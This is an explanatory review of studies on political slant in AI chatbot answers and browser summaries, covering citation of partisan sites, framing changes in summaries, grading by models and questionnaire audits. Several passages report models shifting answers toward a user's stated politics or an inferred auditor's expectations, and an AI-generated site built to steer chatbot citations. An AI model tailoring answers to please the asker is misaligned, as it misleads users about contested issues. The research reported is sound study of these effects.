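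Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. According to Novaknown, NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the difference may reflect the amount of material rather than a preference in the models. The questions involved sites that NewsGuard had already identified, so the overall figure can't be generalized to all election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

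A single person can achieve something similar. Ben Torres Ezrick runs the Ballot Brief, an election site produced with AI and designed to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

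Search companies can partly resist such efforts. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up a group of fake local news sites in key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. But Google's Gemini still cited partisan sites in 41.7 per cent of its answers in NewsGuard's test.

### Rules about when a summary appears

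Google shows an Overview when it expects one to add something to the ordinary results and is highly confident in the answer. It says it holds Overviews back on sensitive, dangerous or rapidly evolving topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues could only infer them from how often an Overview appeared.

| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All 55,393 queries | 13.7% |
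| Questions | 64.7% |
| Questions beginning with "how" | 84.3% |
| Questions beginning with "who" | 47.9% |
| Queries not phrased as questions | 9.5% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Law and government | 9.6% |
| Politics | 7.5% |
| Beauty and fashion | 3.5% |

The wording of a search strongly affects whether the user gets an AI summary. Someone who types "how will Eastmere's rent cap work" will probably get a model's account of the policy, while someone who types "Eastmere rent cap" will probably get links to competing accounts. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions know less about the subject and depend more on the answer, though they did not test this.

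They interpret the low rate for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion. That is plausible, given Google's stated caution, but the category figures don't prove it. The rate was nearly as low for travel and sport, and even lower for beauty and fashion. Political searches may also be phrased as questions less often, and the comparison between categories doesn't adjust for that.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found Overviews on 93.8 per cent of searches about politicians, which also seems to conflict with the politics figure. This is probably because Xu and colleagues used only trending searches, for which the other study also found low rates. Google seems to show fewer Overviews while a story is developing and more once the subject is established. Because the sample contained only trending searches, just over half of them about sport, the 13.7 per cent figure does not apply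 to Google searches as a whole. Agarwal and Sen recorded people's ordinary searches and found an Overview on 41 per cent.

### Deliberate choices and side effects

Some of these influences are deliberate. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so unfiltered Russian text would teach the model only the state-approved position. Chinese government regulations also serve a political aim, requiring companies to restrict sensitive content in their models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these restrictions from the biases that models inherit from society through their data.

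In other cases, people made a decision for another reason and the slant was a side effect. Public broadcasters that block web crawlers presumably want to control how their work is used, not to give government-controlled outlets more influence. Governments that censor their newspapers are trying to control what their own citizens read. In their commentary *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that such governments may shape training data "inadvertently". In their research paper, they warn that governments now have a stronger incentive to do it on purpose.

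X's guideline is harder to classify. Someone decided that Grok should challenge mainstream narratives, but the audit can't show whether anyone at X wanted or expected this to favour pro-life posts. X can delete the guideline at any time, so if it keeps it now that the effect is public, the slant is no longer accidental.

A model's political answers can change even when nobody has made a decision about politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean to either side. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass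 Test* (2025) reports that four models' scores on that test often shifted after further training, whatever the training material contained. A developer who searched the material for political bias could have found none, and would have had to test the model's answers to discover the change.

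## How much do summaries change the framing of their source?

Researchers can see what a model changed by comparing its summary with the original article, whereas an answer to an open question has no original to compare it with. The results look contradictory at first. One team describes the changes as a bias that models pass on to readers, while another finds that they make political news more neutral.

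### Counting changed labels

The usual method is to label every source text and every summary, for example as positive, neutral or negative, and count the pairs whose labels differ. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, call the result the framing-change fraction:

> φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

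Here n is the number of pairs, and I equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The sum Σ runs over all pairs, so φ is the share of summaries whose label changed.

Suppose that a model summarises ten articles about Eastmere.

| Pairs | Label of the article | Label of the summary | I for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Negative | Negative | 0 |
| 4 | Negative | Neutral | 1 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
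| 8 | Neutral | Negative | 1 |
| 9 | Positive | Positive | 0 |
| 10 | Positive | Neutral | 1 |

Three labels changed, so φ = 3/10, or 30 per cent. Pairs 4 and 10 moved towards neutral and pair 8 moved away from it, but all three count equally in φ. A model that turned three neutral articles into alarming ones would also score 30 per cent. It therefore helps to calculate a separate rate for each direction. The model toned down two of the six articles that weren't neutral (33 per cent) and added a tone to one of the four that were (25 per cent).

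Sentiment is also a crude stand-in for framing. An article that blames landlords for high rents and a summary that blames the council could both get the label "negative", and φ would record no change.

### Interviews and product reviews

Alessa and colleagues applied the measure to 1,000 interviews broadcast by NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the labelling. The framing changed in an average of 21.86 per cent of cases across four models. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives 26.42 per cent.

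The difference comes from two models, Qwen and Gemma, which Alessa and colleagues added after a peer reviewer asked why they were missing. The eight original figures in the table average 21.86 per cent, and all twelve average 26.42 per cent.

| Model | Framing changed, interviews | Framing changed, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
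| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (added) | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (added) | 41.9% | 26.5% |

These figures are a poor estimate of what today's chatbots do, because the models tested are old and mostly small. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* classes three of the six as small and one as medium-sized, and GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind ChatGPT's current models. But the figures don't show that the problem fades with newer models, since the two most recent of the six changed the framing of interviews most often.

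In the published transitions for the four original models, slightly more than half of the label changes for interviews were towards neutral. Nearly all the others were from neutral to negative or, less often, to positive, and changes between positive and negative were very rare. For reviews, about three-quarters of the changes were towards neutral, usually because the summary played down praise.

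Some of these changes are hard to call distortions. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's price and apps but complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions the apps as well as the return, and a reader could reasonably call the original review negative too.

Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries give too much weight to the opening of the source. They split each text into thirds, used a separate model to represent the meaning of each third and of the summary as a list of numbers, and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards the opening if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle. The rate was 5.94 per cent in the first version and 10.12 per cent in the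 published one, again because Qwen and Gemma scored higher.

In the Eastmere article, the 31 per cent rise in rents comes near the beginning and the loss of flats near the end, so a model with this habit would tend to favour supporters of the cap. But the measure ignores the last third of the text, and Alessa and colleagues describe the 0.05 threshold as a simple heuristic. They also assume that every part of an interview matters equally. The area chair who oversaw the peer review rejected this assumption because summarising would be pointless if it were true. The assumption would be even less suitable for news articles, which usually put the most important facts first.

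Telling a model to be unbiased made little difference to its framing. When Llama 3 8B was told to preserve the sentiment and cover the whole text, φ fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for interviews and rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent for reviews. With the same instructions, the share of review summaries that favoured the opening of the text rose from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent.

### What three browsers do to political news

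Xia and colleagues tested the summary buttons that people use in Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, a program opened 13,777 political articles in each browser and requested the default summary, producing 41,331 summaries. The articles were published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. The researchers had also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two outlets on the right, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

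In the average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge was the most accurate, with 88.3 per cent of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4 per cent and Chrome with 76.6 per cent. No browser was significantly more accurate for outlets on one side than on the other.

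Many of the faults were minor. Some sentences counted as unverifiable because they added correct background, such as that the Sensex and Nifty share indices are Indian. One counted as contradicted because it corrected the article's wrong title for Anthony Fauci's book. The researchers checked 880 sentences by hand and found only nine invented claims, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained an invented claim.

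To measure changes in framing, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the political lean, anger and fear in each article and summary, and used a smaller classifier for negativity.

| Quality | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right lean | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

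In the study, 5.3 per cent of neutral articles gained a leftward or rightward lean when summarised. The overview gives 2.6 per cent because it averages the two shifts instead of adding them. The figure for anger includes summaries that went from strong to moderate anger. Judging by the published counts, a little under half of the angry articles received a summary with no anger.

The browsers removed slant much more often than they added it, but about seven in ten politically slanted articles received summaries that were just as slanted. The browsers also gave 78 per cent of the most engaging articles less engaging summaries, and nearly three-quarters of articles with a personal tone more impersonal ones.

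The results varied by subject. Of the articles about gender and diversity that GPT-5.2 had labelled neutral, 14 per cent received left-leaning summaries and 3 per cent right-leaning ones. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36 per cent of right-leaning articles but only 16 per cent of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they instead toned down 45 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones. Some of these groups are small, since the sample contained only 310 articles about gender and diversity in total.

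Summaries of neutral articles also tended to drift towards the politics of the outlet. When the outlet was right-leaning, 9 per cent of the summaries leaned right and 1 per cent leaned left. When it was left-leaning, 6 per cent leaned left and almost none leaned right. A model may be responding to the outlet's reputation, or the article may contain a faint lean that becomes obvious when the text is shortened. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

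### Praise and criticism of the two parties

The browsers treated favourable coverage of Republicans differently from other partisan coverage. The table shows how often they toned down each kind.

| Coverage in the article | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
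| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

Xia and colleagues think the articles may explain much of this. They read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and found that praise often came from upbeat wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism was more often the substance of the story. That would make praise of either party easier to tone down than criticism, but the two rates are almost equal for Democrats.

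They explain this by noting that articles hostile to Republicans tended to be about that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side point in an article that favoured Republicans. The labels for the whole sample offer some support: 27 per cent of the articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14 per cent of those hostile to Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

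This could plausibly explain the average, although 20 articles is a small sample. It can't explain why Edge toned down 53 per cent of the coverage favourable to Republicans and Comet 31 per cent. All three browsers summarised the same articles, so that difference must come from the products. Edge also toned down right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones (53 per cent against 34 per cent), while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased. In one of their examples, an article argues that it is misleading to blame Trump for something. Comet's summary reported that argument, while Edge's summary first said that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible".

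Hostile articles about Republicans were five times as common as favourable ones, so the browsers toned down more of them in absolute terms. On average, the share of texts hostile to Republicans fell from 30.5 per cent of the articles to 25.0 per cent of the summaries, and the share favourable to them fell from 6.1 to 4.4 per cent. Because the favourable share fell by a larger proportion, somebody who read all the summaries would see 5.6 hostile texts about Republicans for each favourable one, up from 5.0 in the articles. In Edge the ratio rose to 7.2. For Democrats it fell from 2.8 to 2.4 on average.

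### Do models drift to the centre?

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, studied nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They first had each model label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, and compared the answers with labels from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news. The three categories were equally common, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude did best, matching the AllSides label 48 per cent of the time. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

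Each model then summarised another 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) under four instructions: to be faithful to the article, or to write from the centre, the left or the right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the results. When asked for a right-leaning summary, Grok produced one 83 per cent of the time, Claude 61 per cent and Qwen 3, a smaller open model, 7 per cent. Most models were better at producing left-leaning summaries. When a model failed to produce the lean it was asked for, the summary was usually labelled centrist and seldom labelled as leaning the opposite way, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues call "center-collapse".

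They attribute it largely to safety training, which may make models prefer cautious language. That could well be part of the reason, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training. The small models may also be bad at imitating partisan writing.

The faithful summaries are closer to what people get when they press a summary button than the summaries written with a requested slant. For the five commercial models, Gemini's label for the faithful summary matched the AllSides label for the article only 41 to 44 per cent of the time. But Gemini had matched AllSides on only about 47 per cent of the original articles in the first test, so summarising seems to have reduced agreement by a few percentage points at most. The study is good evidence that most models are reluctant or unable to write partisan summaries, but weak evidence that they make ordinary summaries more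 centrist.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The best-known study of AI and news appears much more negative than the browser audit. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing and "editorialisation", meaning comment or characterisation that the assistant adds.

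The EBU and BBC found significant issues in 45 per cent of AI answers and sourcing problems in 31 per cent, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU also reported major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The EBU and BBC saw improvements since an earlier BBC study. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures to argue for stricter rules, although the products had changed considerably by then.

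The 45 per cent figure counts answers with misleading links as well as those with loaded adjectives, so it isn't a measure of framing. The companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists several faults that affect framing, including an over-confident tone and answers that change too readily with the wording of the question.

The contrast with Xia and colleagues is partly due to the task, because the assistants had to find their own sources, whereas a browser already has the article. The units also differ, since the EBU counted answers with at least one significant issue and Xia and colleagues counted sentences. Their results would look worse if they had counted whole summaries, because only 42 per cent of Comet's summaries, 25 per cent of Edge's and 12 per cent of Chrome's had no unsupported sentence. Even these figures aren't equivalent to the EBU's, because an unsupported sentence is often a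 smaller fault than a significant issue.

Alessa and colleagues found about as much change as Xia and colleagues, but the two teams described it differently. The browsers toned down 34.8 per cent of the 6,759 negative articles and made 8.8 per cent of the other 7,018 negative. That is about 2,970 changed labels per browser, so φ is 21.6 per cent, close to the scores of the four original models on interviews in the older study. Alessa and colleagues treat any change as a possible source of bias, and found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a summary that had become more positive. Xia and colleagues treat a move towards neutral as an improvement, which is a judgement about what readers need.

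The results still differ in the direction of the changes. About four-fifths of the changes in negativity in the browser summaries were towards neutral, compared with slightly more than half in the interview summaries. Newer models may write more neutrally, or interviews may be harder to summarise than articles, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

### What happens when a language model does the grading

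Apart from the EBU's, nearly all these figures depend on labels that a model assigned. One peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues compared this to proofreading one's own writing, because models with similar training may share blind spots. Readers can check some parts of this problem with the published numbers.

Random grading mistakes inflate φ. Alessa and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 500 Amazon reviews, and its label matched the customer's star rating 92 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate on every text, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are unrelated, it would get exactly one of the two labels wrong in 14.7 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), even if no summary changed the framing. Three of the four original models had a φ of 14.5 to 16.0 per cent on reviews, so the grader's mistakes alone could account for those results.

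That calculation is probably too harsh. A grader that misreads a review may misread its summary in the same way, and some customers' ratings don't match what they wrote. But the check covered only reviews, and interviews are much less like the simple case of a customer who likes or dislikes a product.

Xia and colleagues compared their automatic labels with a person's labels for 25 articles and 75 summaries. The labels matched on 85 per cent of the texts for negativity, 80 per cent for political lean and anger, and 74 per cent for fear. Two people labelling the same texts agreed on political lean only 79 per cent of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the question itself. If the classifier were 85 per cent accurate and its mistakes on an article and its summary were independent, it would report a false change in 25.5 per cent of pairs, more than the 21.6 per cent that the audit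 found. So either the classifier often makes the same mistake on both texts, or it is more accurate than this small check suggests. Either way, φ is weak evidence of how many summaries really changed their source's tone.

The direction of the change is more reliable. Negative and other articles were almost equally common in the sample, so random mistakes should have moved about as many labels in each direction. Instead, negative texts made up 49 per cent of the articles but only 36 per cent of the summaries. The figures for fear are the least reliable, because fear labels were the least accurate and the rates of removal and addition were closest.

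A systematic error could still produce such a shift, and length is the most likely cause. The negativity classifier responds to insults, sarcasm and strongly critical wording, and a long article has more room for these than a summary does. The classifier was also trained on news outlets' Facebook posts, which are usually much shorter than articles. Summaries may therefore seem less negative partly because they are short, which would also apply to summaries written by people. A comparison with journalists' summaries of the same length would show how much length matters, but neither team made one. When a reviewer raised this, Alessa and colleagues replied that people can't write summaries on the scale at which companies use AI, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That may be a fair question for a company deciding whether to offer summaries, but the reply doesn't show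 how much of the change is due to AI.

These problems affect comparisons between browsers less, because the articles and the grader were the same for all three. Edge toned down anger in 73 per cent of angry articles, Chrome in 53 per cent and Comet in 42 per cent. These gaps reflect how the products write, unless the grader reacts to some difference in the summaries' length or layout.

The labels also miss most omissions, because GPT-5.2 assessed each summary without seeing the article. It might detect that Summary A sounds sympathetic to tenants, but not that the summary leaves out the article's prediction of a loss of rental flats. If the browser removed the sympathetic wording but still left out the prediction, GPT-5.2 could well label the summary neutral, and the audit would record a reduction in bias.

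## Which way do models lean when there is no single source to follow?

A chatbot asked whether Eastmere's rent cap is a good idea has no article to be faithful to, and one asked for a digest of the week's coverage has several that disagree. In both cases, researchers need a standard other than faithfulness to a single source.

Researchers can control the input. If a model receives articles about the cap from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing newspaper, and its summary reads mostly like one of them, the model has favoured that newspaper. Researchers can also ask matched questions, such as one for the case in favour of the cap and one for the case against it, and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes the company's own test, in which a pair of answers can fail because one has better evidence or a deeper argument, even if both are helpful.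 Finally, researchers can let the public set the standard by asking people of different politics which way an answer leans.

### Balanced articles, unbalanced summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, grouped 742 American news articles into 181 events, each covered by outlets that AllSides rates as left, centre and right. To test balance, they gave 13 open-weight models equal numbers of articles from each side, in random order, and asked for a comprehensive summary. They then scored the summaries with a small classifier trained to recognise political leanings. A balanced summary should score about a third each for left, centre and right.

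| Model family | Left | Centre | Right | Right, lowest and highest by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google), four sizes | 31% | 14% | 55% | 38–66% |
| Llama 3 (Meta), four sizes | 36% | 10% | 54% | 50–56% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), five sizes | 44% | 9% | 47% | 39–51% |

The first three columns of figures are averages across the sizes in each family. In 10 of the 13 models, the right had a larger share than the left, and the centre's share never reached a quarter.

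The missing centre may come from the classifier. The expected third is based on AllSides' ratings of the publishers, whereas the shares in the summaries come from the classifier's labels for the text. A classifier that seldom assigns "centre" would produce this pattern even from balanced summaries, and one that assigns "right" too often would produce the apparent lean. Other models make different errors, and those tested in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

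As with the browsers, the differences between models are better evidence than the shares. The largest Gemma model scored 25 per cent left and 66 per cent right, while the smallest Qwen model scored 54 per cent left and 39 per cent right. Two people who asked these models to summarise the same coverage could get noticeably different summaries.

Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Gemma's summaries moved to the right as the models grew beyond the smallest, while Llama's lean hardly changed with size. Huang and colleagues also measured the gap between the most and least represented sides across all the events, counted in sentences. It was 48 percentage points for the second-largest Gemma model, 58 for the largest, and 61 for the largest Llama model, the widest gap of all. Whether a larger model was fairer also depended on the measure. The largest Qwen model had the narrowest gap in its family,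 but it did worse than all 12 other models on how far a summary departs from the political mix of its sources.

The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 comparisons, so these models did not simply favour whichever side came first. When the researchers added instructions against bias, the medium-sized model in each family mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. The study included no commercial chatbots, and these open models are now fairly old.

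### What Americans of both parties see

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed pairs of anonymous answers to 10,007 Americans, who gave 180,126 ratings, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

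*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because people tend to see their own side's views as neutral.

The lean that people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as large as the one they saw in Google's. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. People saw the second-largest lean in models from xAI, whose owner promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, people placed Grok furthest to the left, as Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture*. Gemini was the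 only major model without a noticeable lean.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

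Instructions to answer neutrally reduced the slant people saw, particularly among Republicans. People also rated the neutral answers as better and more trustworthy, and said they would be more likely to use the model. They generally preferred an unslanted answer even to one that favoured their own party.

The raters judged how an answer came across and had no list of what it left out. The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful consideration" more often. A model could presumably add these words to Summary A of the Eastmere article, still omit the loss of flats, and get a better rating. Harrison also quotes Hall's warning that neutrality is "not a panacea", because people may see a correct answer as biased. But human ratings at least avoid the problem of models grading models. Hall reports that models' judgements of political bias often differ from the public's,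 and criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on models' judgements in their own tests.

### Six chatbots in June 2026

In the best-known recent comparison, the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six newer models questions from the same study, with a limit of 30 words per answer. Schaul read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the share of answers in each category, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions.

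| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Left only minus right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

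Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in 73 per cent of its answers and was balanced overall because it took different sides on different questions. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention.

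Google and OpenAI told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's objection. Its author repeated the test on two of the models, got similar results, and then removed the unusual conditions one after another.

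| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The system prompt contained the word limit and instructions to write at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, avoid the first person and give "the essay" no title. It did not mention politics. On the fringe questions, few people in one of the parties hold the position assigned to it. One of these questions was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. An answer that rejects conquest counts as left-leaning, although most Republicans would agree with it.

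So the 80 per cent figure greatly exaggerates how one-sided ChatGPT is in an ordinary conversation. But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. The LessWrong author used two stronger models to grade answers from the most realistic version of the test by a stricter standard. By that standard, 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 per cent of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. All of Claude's answers still gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration, as did about four-fifths of GPT-5.5's. The grading models also came from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the author checked samples by hand.

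The Post's thirty-word limit would be odd in a chat, but it is roughly what fits in a phone notification, and Grok's explanations on X are single sentences. If brevity makes models more one-sided, a company's short summaries may lean further than its chatbot does, even when both use the same model. None of these studies tested that directly.

### The user's wording and language

Tests like the Post's give every model the same wording, whereas users often reveal what they think. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of revealing a view in *Confirming Our Biases?*, using matched prompts on ten topics, ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. One prompt states that the user believes abortion is totally justified and asks whether it is. Others reverse the belief, the question or both. Half of the 160 prompts also ask the model to support or challenge the user's view.

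Adas and colleagues designed their study to separate a model's own lean from its tendency to agree with the user. A model that always considered abortion justified would agree with the user in half of the prompts that give no instruction. A higher rate therefore means the user's opinion influenced the answer. Across 14,400 responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they found that answers systematically moved towards the framing of the prompt, even on factual questions.

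The prompts are blunter than most real ones and require a yes or no answer. But *Framing the Narrative* showed that a single contested term can have a similar effect, even when the user has not asked for a slanted answer.

The strongest evidence on language is still Waight and colleagues' comparison, in which annotators usually found a model's answers about China's government more favourable in Chinese than in English. That gap concerned one country's leaders and institutions, so it can't be extended to topics such as abortion or housing. Huang and colleagues used only English articles, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected ratings only from Americans.

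The meaning of "left" varies by country, so an answer that seems slanted in the United States may be unremarkable in Canada. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that conservatives in most other English-speaking countries widely accept public health insurance, which counts as a left-wing position in the United States.

### Why questionnaires are a poor guide to summaries

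Many claims that AI leans left come from political questionnaires, in which a model must choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three of these questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the usual neutral prompt, every model leaned left on all three.

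The researchers then repeated the test with one added sentence about the person asking. Without that sentence, the six models had been closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view, the range fell to 14 to 43 per cent, so all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85 to 93 per cent.

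Törnberg and Schimmel think that models assume the ordinary questionnaire comes from someone who expects left-leaning answers. When asked who was likely to be asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one in 75 per cent of cases. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it. The added sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", could also be read as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Either way, the score depends heavily on something other than the political question.

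A summary button gives the model no such multiple-choice format and usually no statement of the reader's politics. The task is also different, so a model's questionnaire answer on whether rent control does more harm than good would not show whether its summary would mention the vouchers, attribute the forecast to the economists or start with the close vote. All six models leaned left on the questionnaires, while most of the models that summarised balanced sets of articles scored further to the right. The two kinds of test used different models and graders, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give no reason to infer one from the other.

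Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed commercial models were much more progressive on cultural issues than open-weight ones, and concluded that a single left–right score is not enough to describe a model's politics.

### Do the major systems lean the same way?

The major systems mostly lean left when they answer open questions about American politics, though by very different amounts. In the Post's comparison, no model gave right-leaning answers more often than left-leaning ones, not even the two whose owners market them to conservatives. Rival companies train their models on similar text. The LessWrong author suggests other shared causes, including trust in academic and mainstream news sources and a wish to suit users in many countries, but did not test them. The direction also seems fairly stable. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven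 chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had clearly changed as politics in Washington shifted.

The difference in the size of the models' leans matters a great deal for the public as a whole, because ChatGPT and Gemini together handled about four-fifths of Americans' prompts to AI assistants in June 2026, according to Comscore. In the Post's test that month, ChatGPT was the most one-sided model tested and Gemini the least. Any lean they share would add up across their users, but the test suggests that the shared lean is much smaller than ChatGPT's own.

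The evidence for a common lean is weaker still for summaries. The three browsers in Xia and colleagues' audit removed a lean more often than they added one. The open models in the balanced-input study differed even within a family, and one line in X's template made Grok's explanations favour pro-life posts. On questionnaires, models also adapt their answers to what users reveal about themselves. If they do the same in everyday use, a conservative and a progressive who ask the same chatbot about the rent cap may each get an account that leans their way.

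## Do readers change their minds?

To test whether slanted summaries change readers' minds, researchers give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same subject and then ask everyone the same questions. In the experiments so far, readers' opinions usually moved a little towards the account they had read. The shift was clearer when someone had told the model to take a side than when the model had no such instruction.

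### What an effect size means

Suppose that 500 people read Summary A of the Eastmere article, 500 others read Summary B, and everyone then rates the rent cap from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Readers of A give it 4.7 on average and readers of B give it 4.4. Whether a gap of 0.3 is large depends on how much people disagree anyway. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, therefore divides the gap by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the calculation is:

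> d = (4.7 − 4.4) / 1.5 = 0.2

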